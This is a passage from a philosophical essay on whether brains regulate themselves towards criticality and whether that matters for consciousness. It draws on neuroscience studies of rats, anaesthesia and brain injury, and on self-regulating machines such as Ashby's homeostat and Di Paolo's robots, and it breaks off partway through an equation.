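The critical region may be much broader in brains than the discussion so far has assumed, because their wiring is uneven. Moretti and Muñoz (2013), in *Griffiths phases and the stretching of criticality in brain networks*, simulated networks made of modules within modules, like those of the cortex. They found a Griffiths phase, a range of settings in which activity looks critical, instead of a single critical point.

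The durations of activity in an uneven network can follow a power law without the network being at a critical point, because some parts are more excitable than the rest. Even when the network as a whole is subcritical, activity can continue for a long time in one of these parts. Large excitable regions are rare, but activity lasts much longer in them. Suppose that each additional ten neurons make such a region ten times rarer and its activity last ten times longer. Activity that lasts a thousand times longer is then a thousand times rarer, which is a power law.

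In one of Moretti and Muñoz's artificial networks, avalanches followed power laws at every spreading rate from 2.60 to 2.79, a range of about 7%. On a map of the connections among 998 human brain regions, the range was 0.016 to 0.020, or 25%. In the artificial networks, the response to a small stimulus was also very large throughout such a range, so the benefits of criticality don't seem to require an exact setting either.

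Moretti and Muñoz think a broad region makes self-organization easier. *The topology of large Open Connectome networks for the human brain* (2015) raises the more radical possibility that brains don't need self-tuning at all, because their wiring puts them in a Griffiths phase. But if a network has so many shortcuts that every neuron is only a few steps from every other, no part of it is isolated enough to sustain activity by itself, and in very large networks the phase shrinks and disappears.

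In *Optimal Griffiths Phase in Heterogeneous Human Brain Networks* (2025), Wu, Chialvo and colleagues combined brain scans of 990 people with a model of 246 brain regions. Giving the regions different excitabilities, as in real brains, widened the near-critical range. They estimated that about 78% of the participants were inside the Griffiths phase. Participants near the middle of the phase did best on memory tests. The estimate is indirect because they found the edges of the phase in the model and then translated them into levels of synchrony in the scans. To find the edges, they used a cutoff for how closely avalanches fitted a power law, which they describe as ad hoc.

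The target may also be broad in another way. Sormunen, Gross and Saramäki (2022), in *Critical Drift in a Neuro-Inspired Adaptive Network*, point out that a brain has many adjustable quantities, so many different combinations of settings can be critical. In their simulation of 100,000 nodes, firing nodes gradually lost incoming links while new links formed at random. The network soon became critical, but the average number of links per node kept rising long afterwards. This was because the rule tended to remove the links that passed on the most activity, and the network needed a larger number of ordinary links to make up for them. When Sormunen and colleagues froze the network at different points in this drift, it was always critical but wired differently.

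A self-regulating network can be critical in many arrangements, and an engineer who copies it copies only one of them. The original may change to another arrangement while the copy keeps the first, although both remain critical.

A Griffiths phase would create a difficulty for the mechanism claim, which makes a working regulator a condition of consciousness. If wiring alone kept some people's brains near criticality, a regulator might do very little for them. The claim would still imply that these people would lose consciousness if the regulator stopped, even though their brains would stay near-critical without it.

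### Self-tuned criticality in the ear

Biologists and physicists can describe the regulator in more detail in the case of hearing. Hair cells in the inner ear turn vibrations into nerve signals. In *Auditory sensitivity provided by self-tuned critical oscillations of hair cells*, Camalet, Duke and colleagues proposed that each cell sits at the boundary between being still and vibrating by itself. At this boundary, called a Hopf bifurcation, the response grows with the cube root of the force. A sound that pushes a thousand times harder moves the cell's sensory hairs only ten times as far, so the cell can detect very faint sounds and still cope with loud ones.

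In their model, the control parameter is the concentration of calcium, C. The hairs are still when C is above a critical value and vibrate when it is below. While they are still, pumps in the cell membrane remove calcium and C falls. When C passes the critical value, the hairs start to vibrate, which opens channels that let calcium back in. In its simplest form, the feedback is

(1/C) × dC/dt = (1/τ) × (x²/δ² − 1),

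where x is how far the hairs have moved and δ is a constant. C rises when the movement is larger than δ and falls when it is smaller. The cell settles just on the vibrating side of the boundary, at a relative distance of about (δ/Δ)², where Δ is another length that depends on the cell.

*Mechanical oscillations at the cellular scale* estimates that δ is about 1 nanometre and Δ about 100, which puts the cell within one part in 10,000 of the critical point. If δ were twice as large, the cell would still be within four parts in 10,000. As in the neural models, the constant matters but doesn't have to be exact.

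Camalet and colleagues called this self-tuned criticality, in contrast with the self-organized criticality of sandpiles, which emerges from many interacting parts. In self-tuned criticality, a specific feedback loop holds a specific quantity near its critical value. Muñoz's *Colloquium* (2017) cites evidence that the ear regulates its ion concentrations in this way, but notes that a single hair cell isn't critical in the collective sense that a network is.

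Homeostatic plasticity in the brain is more like the feedback loop that keeps a hair cell near its critical point than like a sandpile. "Self-tuned" is therefore arguably the better description of brains too, and it makes the regulator's role clearer. But few people would say that a hair cell has experiences, so such a regulator is evidently not enough for consciousness. A defender of the mechanism claim could reply that only collective criticality counts.

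### Who tunes the tuner

In the brain, τ and u correspond to properties of cells, such as how quickly a synapse replaces its transmitter. Genes and development largely determine these properties, and natural selection has shaped the genes. Bonachela and colleagues conclude that if cortical networks turn out to be truly critical, something must have tuned or "selected" their parameters, and they suggest that homeostatic regulation or evolution might have done so. Wu and colleagues go further and call the Griffiths phase an evolved adaptive mechanism. But they compared living people with one another, which can't show that evolution favoured the phase for its benefits.

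A brain and a self-regulating chip therefore have similar arrangements, as the table shows.

| System | What sets W | What sets the constants of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set network | An engineer | There is no rule |
| Self-regulating network | Its own activity, through the rule | An engineer |
| Self-regulating network designed by automated search | Its own activity, through the rule | A search program |
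| Living brain, if it regulates itself to criticality | Its own activity, through plasticity | Evolution and development |

This is a problem for the origin claim, because neither version of it includes brains while excluding self-regulating chips. If nothing outside a conscious system may have set the quantities that make it critical, brains are excluded, because they don't determine their own genes. If the claim is only about W, so that outside causes may set the constants of the rule, brains are included, but so is any chip with a suitable rule.

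The more lenient version still excludes the hand-set network, but it is hard to say why that should matter. An engineer who wants W to be 1.005 can set it directly or set u to 0.2 and wait, and either choice leads to the same W. The important difference is that a rule is still running in the second case, which supports the mechanism claim but not the origin claim.

The best reply is that an engineer chooses u to make a network critical, whereas evolution, without any design, preserves whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce. One could therefore say that a brain's criticality is its own in a way that a chip's is not.

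The lack of a design can't matter much by itself. Imagine that one engineer calculates that u should be 0.1, while another runs a program that tries random values and keeps whichever gives the longest power law. A third engineer has never heard of criticality and picks 0.1 because she wants 1% of the neurons to fire. If the three networks are otherwise identical, it would be very strange for their experiences to depend on what their builders were thinking.

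The point about survival is stronger because it explains what the regulation is for. A brain's constants have the values they do partly because those values helped its ancestors survive, so regulating activity is arguably a function of the brain in the same sense that pumping blood is a function of the heart. But if Gros is right, the function is to keep the brain active, and criticality is only a by-product.

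An engineer could also imitate selection. She could start with thousands of networks that have random constants, delete every network that falls silent, and copy the rest with small changes. After many generations, the networks would have their constants because those constants had kept earlier networks from being deleted. A defender of the reply will probably say that this isn't real survival, since the networks do nothing to maintain themselves and only the engineer's program threatens them. This objection is fair, but it relies on the stakes claim, which is about what a system has to do now to stay in existence. A living brain would meet that condition even if an engineer had chosen every one of its constants.

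## What brains show when criticality is disturbed from outside

Of the two imagined networks, only the self-regulating one recovered after weakening of all its connections. Researchers can't make a hand-set copy of a rat's brain, but they can push a real brain away from criticality with a drug, an electrode or a change in what the animal sees, and see how consciousness changes. If consciousness depends only on the brain's present state, it should disappear when criticality is lost and return when it is restored, whatever caused the change. If consciousness also depends on a working regulator, a brain that has lost its regulator should be unconscious even near criticality.

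### Rats with one eye closed

Zhengyu Ma, Keith Hengen and colleagues (2019) tested whether a living cortex returns to criticality after a disturbance. They tracked the spikes of individual neurons in the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days. The network stayed near criticality in both light and darkness, but when the experimenters blocked vision in one eye, the network moved far from criticality and took about 48 hours to return.

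They used a stricter test than looking for a single power law. Suppose the probability of an avalanche of size s falls off as s^(−a), the probability of a duration t falls off as t^(−b), and avalanches of duration t have an average size proportional to t^c. The share of avalanches lasting longer than t is then proportional to t^(−(b−1)), and the share larger than s is proportional to s^(−(a−1)). If the longest avalanches are also the largest, these are the same avalanches, so

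c = (b − 1)/(a − 1).

In a simple branching network at criticality, a = 1.5 and b = 2, so c should be 2. An avalanche that lasts twice as long should be four times as large.

In *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Hengen calls this relation the only true signature of criticality so far. That is probably too strong, because the relation's derivation requires power laws and a tight link between size and duration, and a network might have both without being critical. Still, the relation is harder to satisfy by accident than a single power law.

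Surprisingly, criticality broke down more than a day before the firing rates of individual neurons changed, and the firing rates recovered more than 30 hours after criticality did. The simple rule in the two-network example can't produce this sequence, because it reacts only to firing. The result is also hard to reconcile with Gros's suggestion that near-criticality is a side effect of keeping the brain active.

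The cortex may return to criticality without measuring its distance from it. *Criticality, Connectivity, and Neural Disorder*, a review, describes a model that Ma and colleagues built to explain their results. In the model, synaptic scaling adjusts all of a neuron's incoming connections together to bring its firing back to a target. A second rule strengthens or weakens individual connections according to the timing of spikes. Neither rule uses a measure of criticality. When Ma and colleagues removed synaptic scaling, the model could no longer recover critical dynamics after a drop in input. The model also needed the right wiring of inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire. When that wiring was slightly wrong, no settings of the plasticity rules made the model critical.

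Removing synaptic scaling is the right kind of test for the mechanism claim, but Ma and colleagues did it only in the model, and the rats kept their regulators. The rats also kept behaving freely while part of their visual cortex was far from criticality, so a local loss of criticality doesn't abolish consciousness. This is compatible with a theory about the brain as a whole.

### Criticality as a set point

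Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew proposed in 2025 that the brain's stabilizing processes share criticality as their target, or set point. On their account, evolution, development and sleep all serve to keep the brain near criticality because it learns best there.

In *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Shew points out, like Sormunen and colleagues, that many different combinations of settings can be critical, and he says the benefits fade only gradually outside them. He therefore thinks the old objection that a brain is too messy to stay at an exact mathematical point misunderstands what criticality requires. Hengen compared this to body temperature, which nobody denies is regulated even though it is sometimes a tenth of a degree off.

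Hengen and Shew also expect healthy, awake brains to leave criticality at times. Hengen's example is a rat that has pressed a lever 25,000 times. During the next press, its brain activity has a rigid structure in space and time, so it isn't critical. Its brain returns to criticality when the rat walks away. He thinks something similar happens in the brain of a basketball player taking a practised shot.

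This is a problem for the strong hypothesis that criticality is necessary for consciousness, because the rat is awake throughout. A defender could reply that only some parts of the brain leave criticality, or that a habitual action involves less experience than exploring does. The second reply is plausible for the lever press itself, but the rat presumably still sees the lever.

In Washington University in St. Louis' *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen argues that Alzheimer's disease destroys the brain's ability to maintain criticality, probably years before anyone notices memory problems. If he is right, many people whose regulators are failing are leading ordinary conscious lives. This doesn't refute the mechanism claim, because these people still have a regulator, though a weakened one. But it suggests that experience doesn't fade in step with the capacity to regulate. It is an equal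 problem for the view that experience fades in step with criticality, since on Hengen's account these people are losing criticality too.

### Slow regulators and sudden changes

A sleeper can wake within seconds of hearing an alarm, but *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* reports that synaptic scaling works over hours to days in rodents. At a steady pace, five seconds would cover about 0.003% of the rats' 48-hour recovery. The slow regulators in a person's brain, and the connection strengths they control, therefore barely change in the seconds it takes to wake, so something faster has to explain the waking.

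Some adaptation is much faster. In *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* (2017), researchers removed a turtle's brain with an eye still attached and kept the tissue alive. They left the eye in darkness, then suddenly projected a movie onto its retina. The visual cortex responded intensely and was briefly far from criticality, then settled near it while the movie continued. The network detected stimuli better during the initial burst and distinguished between them better after it had settled.

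So a brain can move back towards criticality without a body to keep alive, which shows that regulating criticality and regulating a body are separable. This doesn't count against the stakes claim, which is about consciousness. It also doesn't favour the mechanism claim, because this process, like other fast plasticity, counts as part of the present dynamics.

Sleep also separates the regulation of criticality from consciousness. *Sleep restores an optimal computational regime in cortical networks* reports continuous recordings from freely behaving rats over 10 to 14 days. Ordinary waking experience gradually moved the cortex away from criticality, and sleep restored it. Sooter and colleagues found activity furthest from criticality during non-REM sleep, but both findings can be true if sleep prepares the network for the next period of waking.

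On that reading, much of the regulation happens when the animal has little or no experience, and the animal is conscious while its criticality slowly declines. A defender of the mechanism claim can still argue that the capacity for regulation must always be present, even if it doesn't distinguish waking from sleep.

### Anaesthetics as a dial

An anaesthetist can change a brain's state within minutes by adjusting the dose of a drug. *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* treats the dose of propofol, a common anaesthetic, much as a physicist treats temperature. If the waking brain is close to a phase transition, raising the concentration of propofol should push it across. The paper reports that loss of responsiveness was associated with such a transition.

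But a person who can't respond may still be having experiences. In *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness*, Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024) separated unresponsiveness from loss of experience by comparing propofol, xenon and ketamine. They analysed recordings from 60 scalp electrodes on each of 15 healthy young adults, five per drug. All 15 became unresponsive. Afterwards, those given propofol or xenon reported no experiences, while those given ketamine described vivid dreams.

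Under propofol and xenon, the branching ratio fell and there were fewer large avalanches, as expected if the brain had become subcritical. The gap between the two sides of the exponent relation also grew. None of these measures changed significantly under ketamine, which left people unresponsive but still conscious. Criticality was therefore associated with consciousness rather than responsiveness, as ConCrit predicts.

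Maschke and colleagues also used these recordings to predict how each brain would respond to a disturbance. Other researchers had given each participant magnetic pulses through the skull and calculated the perturbational complexity index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a pulse sets off a varied, widespread response. Using only the activity before the pulses, Maschke and colleagues' model predicted the index with an average error of 0.065 for people whose data they had not used to fit it. A cutoff of 0.35 separated all recordings of conscious participants from all recordings of unconscious ones.

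The study had only five people per drug, so failing to find a change under ketamine is weak evidence that there was none. Ketamine did reduce the number of long-lasting avalanches. The classification also relies on what people remembered after waking, so someone who had forgotten a dream would count as unconscious. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* (Varley, Sporns and colleagues, 2020) compared the two drugs using electrodes placed directly on the brain of a single macaque, and also found that propofol disrupted criticality more.

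A brain can also be near more than one critical boundary. Besides avalanches, Maschke and colleagues looked at the edge of chaos, where small differences in a network's starting state stop fading and begin to grow. Propofol and xenon moved the brain further from both boundaries, but in different directions, making its avalanches subcritical while pushing it further into chaos. The researchers had expected xenon to make avalanches supercritical.

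Maschke and colleagues cite Toker and colleagues (2022), who found that brain activity in patients with disorders of consciousness was far from the edge of chaos and moved closer as they recovered, while LSD brought healthy people's brain activity closer than normal. In a later paper, *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, Toker and colleagues extended the idea to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals from the senses to the cortex and between parts of the cortex. Both the cortex and the thalamus were near the edge of chaos during waking. Anaesthesia and seizures moved them away from it, and the two regions exchanged more information the closer they were to it.

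Researchers have also used drugs to tune cortex towards criticality in living brains, which is a form of designer tuning. Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, changed the strength of inhibition in the part of rats' cortex that responds to their whiskers, and recorded its activity. The cortex could distinguish the widest range of whisker movements in the state they identify as critical. The rats were under the anaesthetic urethane throughout. If urethane had made them unconscious, then having a patch of cortex near criticality isn't enough for consciousness.

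### Waking an anaesthetized monkey

Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020) and Tasserie and colleagues (2022) electrically stimulated the central thalamus of macaques that were still receiving anaesthetic, and the animals showed signs of waking. The cause of this change came from outside the animals.

Neither team measured criticality, so the experiments don't show that stimulation worked by restoring it. It might have, since *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* describes simulations in which activating one class of thalamic neurons moved the cortex towards a critical regime. But according to the same review, nobody has yet directly assessed criticality in thalamic recordings from patients with long-lasting disorders of consciousness.

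If stimulation does restore criticality, it rules out an extreme version of the origin claim, that a brain can't be conscious if an outside agent brought it to criticality. A more moderate defender would reply that the electrode only released connections that the monkey's brain had organized for itself. The experiments can't test this reply, because the experimenters didn't set those connections.

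These results also don't test the mechanism and stakes claims. An outside agent can evidently remove consciousness with a drug and may be able to restore it with an electrode. But the monkeys had homeostatic plasticity and living bodies before, during and after the stimulation, so the results don't show whether consciousness could occur without them.

### Why some people don't wake up

Brain injury is more promising, because it might damage the regulator itself. After a severe injury, some people enter unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state. They open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles but show no sign of awareness. People in a minimally conscious state show signs of awareness intermittently.

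In *Scale-Free Functional Connectivity of the Brain Is Maintained in Anesthetized Healthy Participants* (2014), Liu, Ward and colleagues asked why people recover from anaesthesia but often not from brain injuries that leave them unresponsive. They took six-minute scans of eight healthy volunteers before, during and after sedation with enough propofol to stop them responding to speech. They compared these with six-minute scans of five patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, taken six to ten weeks after injury.

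For each scan, Liu and colleagues divided the brain into about 2,000 small regions, linked any two whose activity rose and fell together closely enough, and counted each region's links. In the volunteers, whether awake, sedated or recovering, the number of links followed a power law, with many poorly connected regions and a few very well connected ones. The patients' scans did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that healthy brains keep organizing themselves towards a critical state even under propofol, and that the patients' brains had lost this ability.

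If they are right, a brain can have the capacity for self-organization without being conscious. The sedated volunteers had this capacity but, as far as anyone could tell, no experience. This fits the idea that the capacity matters for regaining consciousness, not for being conscious at a given moment.

But these measurements don't establish the conclusion. The power law describes the number of links in a map of correlations over six minutes. It isn't a branching ratio, and it doesn't show that a regulator is at work. That may be why the result seems to conflict with Maschke and colleagues' finding that propofol disrupts avalanches lasting a fraction of a second.

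Apart from their injuries, the two groups differed in how they were scanned and how their data were analyzed. The volunteers did a memory task in a 1.5-tesla scanner, while the patients lay at rest in a 3-tesla one. Liu and colleagues required a correlation of 0.2 to link two regions in the volunteers and 0.4 in the patients. They cite a study of 17 comatose patients whose links had the same kind of distribution as those of healthy people, though only five of those patients were later diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome.

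Waking up after anaesthesia doesn't require self-organization. Suppose a drug makes every signal in the two imagined networks 5% weaker without altering the connections. The hand-set network's effective strength drops from 1.01 to 0.96, then returns to 1.01 when the drug wears off. It recovers because the cause is gone, whereas a brain injury remains.

The self-regulating network's rule would instead raise W to about 1.06, bringing the effective strength back to 1.01 while the drug was still present. When the drug wore off, the network would be about 6% above critical until the rule lowered W again. If brains had a regulator this strong and fast, patients would tend to wake up during long operations despite a constant dose. They normally don't, so whatever regulates the brain over those hours is too slow or too weak to cancel the drug.

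Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Identify How Brain Deviates from Criticality in Disorders of Consciousness* (2026) describes a study that combined resting brain scans with measurements of each region's glucose use. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome were further into the subcritical regime than minimally conscious patients on three measures of criticality. A classifier using these measures distinguished the two groups with 92.31% accuracy and predicted patients' outcomes with 76.00% accuracy. It did better than a classifier based on glucose use.

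This supports a link between criticality and consciousness in damaged brains, where anaesthetics can't be the explanation. It provides little evidence about regulation, because the scans measured each brain's state, and a brain could be subcritical because its regulator had failed or because it had lost more connections than a working regulator could make up for. Regions with larger differences in criticality also tended to have larger differences in glucose use, so injury may have reduced metabolism, criticality and consciousness together.

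*A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (Ping, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 15–25% of behaviourally unresponsive patients show brain activity in response to commands to move. Some of the patients diagnosed as unconscious in such studies may therefore be conscious.

### How close the waking brain really is

All of this assumes that waking brains are near criticality. Erdi and Ribeiro (2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, describe that idea as influential but still debated.

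Some evidence conflicts with the idea that criticality supports consciousness. Nautilus' *Do Brains Operate at a Tipping Point?* reports that researchers found signs of criticality in anaesthetized rats, at a level of activity where neurons fired partly in synchrony. In data from awake mice, the neurons spent most of their time firing out of synchrony, away from the supposed critical point. Mauro Copelli, one of the researchers, suggested that the mice might have slept badly. That is possible, but if the idea is right, one would expect the awake animals to be closer to the critical point. Varley and colleagues point out that many of the cell-level studies reporting criticality used anaesthetized animals or neurons grown in a dish.

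Some cultures of neurons grown in a dish pass from subcritical to supercritical activity as they mature and then settle near criticality without anyone tuning them, though others never do. Few people think such a culture is conscious. If it isn't, self-organized criticality in living neurons isn't sufficient for consciousness, and supporters of criticality need to explain what else a brain has that makes it conscious.

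Priesemann estimates that living cortex operates slightly below criticality. Gervais and colleagues think this is likely true of the healthy waking brain, and they conclude from the few available studies that psychedelic drugs bring it closer to criticality. Staying slightly below criticality would protect the brain from seizures, but it would also mean that ordinary consciousness doesn't occur at the point that, according to the theories, is best for it.

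A regulator need not have criticality as its target. In *Homeostatic plasticity and external input shape neural network dynamics*, Zierenberg, Wilting and Priesemann (2018) asked why neurons in a dish fire in bursts separated by near silence while neurons in a living cortex fire continuously, although both presumably follow similar plasticity rules. They propose that external input explains the difference. In their model, the same homeostatic rule produces bursts when input is weak, near-critical activity when it is stronger, and irregular activity when it is stronger still. A network can therefore have a working regulator and be far from criticality, which is a further reason to treat regulation and criticality as separate conditions.

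Sipling and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, suggest that the brain isn't near a critical point, and that memory in the network could instead produce a phase with long-range order, in which distant parts are correlated. Unlike a critical point, such a phase is stable when disturbed, so a brain in it wouldn't need a regulator to stay there. The proposal would have to explain why the rats' visual cortex lost its apparent criticality when one eye was closed and took two days to regain it.

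### Removing the regulator

None of these studies compared a conscious brain that regulates itself with a similar brain that doesn't. To test the mechanism claim, researchers would have to block homeostatic plasticity in an awake animal and keep its brain near criticality by other means, such as stimulation. If the animal still behaved and responded to magnetic pulses as a conscious animal does, that would count against the claim.

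The stimulation would have to follow a fixed schedule, because if a device measured the brain's activity and corrected it, a defender could say that the device had become the brain's regulator. But a fixed schedule might not keep the brain near criticality for long. Slow regulation would make the experiment easier, since the connections would drift little in the first few minutes. A defender who thinks that regulation matters only over longer periods could still dismiss such a quick result.

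The stakes claim is even harder to test in an animal, because the experimenter would have to remove the need for self-maintenance and still tell whether the animal was conscious. The turtle's brain had no body to maintain, and its cortex still adapted to the movie. But its cells were still keeping themselves alive, and without behaviour the experimenters could not judge whether it saw anything.

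## Machines built to regulate themselves

Researchers can't easily switch off an animal's slow regulators while keeping everything else the same, but they can build machines with or without a regulator. But an engineer has to install the regulator and usually sets its target too. If regulation matters for consciousness, it may also matter whether regulation installed by an engineer can become the machine's own.

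### The homeostat

In 1948, the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes its four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet swung away from its central position, its unit sent the other three units a current proportional to the angle, which pushed their magnets to one side or the other. Each connection had settings for the direction and strength of the push. With some settings, the magnets returned to the centre whenever someone displaced them, but with others, each push led to a bigger one and the magnets swung away faster and faster.

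Each unit also had a 25-position switch that could change its settings, so the four units together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so he hadn't designed any of the positions to work. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch began moving from position to position. It stopped when the magnet came back.

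In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, which made it unstable. The first new position of the switch made it stable again. After another reversal, the fourth new position restored stability. Ashby also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication nobody had thought of while building the machine. The homeostat reached stable settings with the fibre in place, and it became unstable when he removed the fibre.

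Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot, which keeps a plane level only if someone has connected it the right way round. An autopilot connected backwards would keep making a slight roll worse. A homeostat connected backwards would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed a limit, it would try other settings until one worked. He estimated that making an ordinary system of 1,000 variables stable requires adjusting at least 1,000 quantities, whereas the designer of a machine like the homeostat has to specify only about six. This is an early example of replacing precise tuning with coarse tuning, which Kinouchi and colleagues describe in neural models.

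The search can take a long time, however. Suppose half of each part's settings are suitable, and all the parts must have suitable settings at once. A machine with four parts would need 16 tries on average, and one with 20 parts would need about a million.

The homeostat found its own settings for staying within bounds that Ashby chose. He wired the relays to close at about 45°, and the machine would have kept to a limit of 30° just as persistently. The limit didn't protect anything, since the machine would have stayed intact even with its magnets stuck to one side.

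The homeostat also didn't regulate itself towards criticality. It could settle on any stable setting, including one far from a critical point. Ashby calls the angles that trigger a switch "critical states", but he means limits, not critical points.

### Robots with inverted vision

About half a century later, Ezequiel Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots that steer towards lights. Each artificial neuron had a target range of activity. When a neuron's activity left that range, its connections changed until the activity returned. Di Paolo then used artificial evolution, repeatedly copying, with small variations, the robots that were best at approaching a series of lights while keeping their neurons within range.

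Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sides of the robots' vision. The robots could no longer approach the lights, and in most cases their neurons went out of range, so their connections started to change. After a long period of steering badly, the robots approached the lights again. They also recovered from large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

The plasticity rule contains nothing about lights. As Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) explain in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, some of the robots had evolved so that approaching lights was linked to keeping their neurons stable, and failing at the first disturbed the second. A robot that became stable again therefore tended to recover its behaviour, even though it had never experienced inverted vision during its evolution.

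The link between keeping neurons within range and steering correctly was imperfect, because nothing would prompt a robot's connections to change if its neurons stayed within range while it steered the wrong way. In *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2008) tried to strengthen the link with a model that makes more use of the network's internal dynamics when there is no sensory input.

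Di Paolo later identified a deeper problem with his robots. He had imposed the target range himself, and it had nothing to do with the robots' survival. If a robot's neurons stayed out of range forever, its connections would keep changing, but the robot would still exist.

Di Paolo and Iizuka state the general principle behind this criticism. If a designer has fully specified a system, and the system can't rebuild itself, it can only follow the laws in its design, however lifelike its behaviour. They compare it to something that runs on rails. It may change with experience, but at some level it reaches a limit that someone else set. For Di Paolo's robots, that limit was the target range.

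Animals didn't choose their targets either, but Di Paolo and Iizuka can reply that an organism's limits result partly from its own activity.

### An instructor in another room

Di Paolo and Iizuka built simulated agents to show why letting a machine choose its own targets isn't enough to solve the problem. The agents moved left and right beneath falling shapes. One signal made them catch circles and avoid diamonds, and another made them do the reverse. The best agents succeeded at each task over 85% of the time.

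Di Paolo and Iizuka then attached a small oscillating circuit to produce the signal, which depended on where the circuit was in its cycle when a shape came into view. The agent now caught some circles and avoided others. An observer might have called it capricious, and in a loose sense it was setting its own goals.

But the circuit could just as well have been in another room, sending its signal by remote control. The designers had replaced a human instructor with a module that did the same job. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that autonomy depends on how the whole system is organized and isn't a function that designers can add.

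The same test applies to regulators. If a separate computer measured a network's firing rate and adjusted its connections, an engineer could move that computer to another room without changing the network's spikes. A rule that works inside every synapse would be harder to move. But Di Paolo and Iizuka say their criticism applies whether the function is in one module or distributed across the system, so spreading a regulator through a network would not by itself make the regulation the network's own.

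Di Paolo and Iizuka prefer a design with two kinds of light and two target ranges for the neurons. Evolution selects robots that keep their neurons in one range while approaching one kind of light, and in the other range while approaching the other kind. A robot should then stick with one kind of light until a disturbance pushes its neurons into the other range. Its behaviour and its internal stability sustain each other, so no module stores its preference. But the designers fixed both ranges, and Di Paolo and Iizuka don't consider these robots fully autonomous.

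Leaving more of the design to artificial evolution doesn't necessarily help. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey in which robots had to find a goal they couldn't see from a distance. A light was next to the goal half the time and far from it the other half. A robot could learn which situation it was in by going to the light first. When the researchers rewarded the robots only for reaching the goal, evolution produced robots that ignored the light, always went the same way and succeeded half the time. Learning evolved only when the researchers also rewarded the early generations for approaching the light.

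Di Paolo and Iizuka infer that a more autonomous machine may require more design. They don't think artificial autonomy is impossible. The designer would create conditions in which a system can form and maintain itself, possibly without a metabolism.

Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could count as autonomous identities beyond the organism. Habits are arguably precarious because they tend to fade without practice, so a robot's habits could be at risk even if its body wasn't. But people lose habits without dying. A robot's habits would satisfy the stakes claim only if the habits, and not the hardware, were the system that might be conscious.

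### Agents that copy a critical system

Unlike these machines, the simulated agents in Aguilera and Bedia's *Criticality as It Could Be* (2017) regulate themselves towards criticality. To design them, Aguilera and Bedia started with a 20-by-20 Ising model, the kind of network of +1 and −1 nodes that Popiel and colleagues used, at its critical temperature. In a very large grid at that temperature, the correlation between distant nodes is proportional to r^(−1/4), where r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance reduces the correlation by only 16%, so even nodes that are far apart tend to agree.

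Aguilera and Bedia recorded the correlations in their grid, most of which were between about 0.5 and 0.7. They then built new networks and gave each pair of connected nodes a target drawn at random from these values. The strength J of each connection changed according to the rule

J ← J + μ × (target correlation − actual correlation).

With μ = 0.01, a pair with a target of 0.6 and an actual correlation of 0.4 would have its connection strengthened by 0.002.

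They first tested the rule on networks of 4 to 64 nodes without bodies. All of them showed a peak in heat capacity, a standard sign of criticality in Ising models, near the temperature at which they had learned. Unlike the original grid, which had equal connections between neighbours, these networks had irregular mixtures of positive and negative connections that differed each time.

Aguilera and Bedia then gave similar networks bodies. Some controlled a car in a valley that had to rock back and forth to gain speed because its engine was too weak to drive straight up the side. Others swung a double pendulum. Each network had six hidden neurons, two motor neurons and four or six sensors. With random connections, only 11.2% of the cars and 7.7% of the pendulums reached the top. Ten agents of each type then learned using the rule, with no goal except to match their target correlations.

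The learned networks could reach the top in both tasks. When Aguilera and Bedia halved all of a car's connection strengths, it could no longer reach the top. When they doubled them, it drove from one hilltop to the other in a more rigid pattern. The car's behaviour was most varied at the learned strengths, where its sensors also shared nearly the maximum amount of information with the rest of the network. These are signs of criticality, but the evidence is only suggestive because networks of 12 or 14 units are too small to have a sharp transition.

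Aguilera and Bedia compare their agents to autopoietic systems because both preserve relations between their components. But the agents don't produce their own components, and they preserve correlations that the researchers measured in a different system. The researchers never told the agents where the critical point was, but they built it into these target correlations. Aguilera and Bedia argue that correlations like these can arise from simple natural processes, such as those in which the rich get richer. An organism might therefore acquire similar targets without a designer.

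The agents satisfy the mechanism claim only while they are learning. If the learning rule were switched off, the network would stay near criticality at least until its surroundings changed, as with the slow plasticity that Zeraati and colleagues describe. It is therefore easy to separate how the agents reached criticality from whether they are still regulating themselves.

Later work, including Vock and Meisel's, has tried to do without targets borrowed from another system. In 2026, Chae, in *Self-Organized Criticality from Protected Mean-Field Dynamics*, analysed a mathematical model of a network that feeds its activity back into itself. The feedback has a strength λ, and a homeostatic term of strength κ restrains activity that grows too large. The overall size of the activity, r, changes at the rate

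dr/dt = r × (−1 + λ/(1 + κ(r² − 1))).

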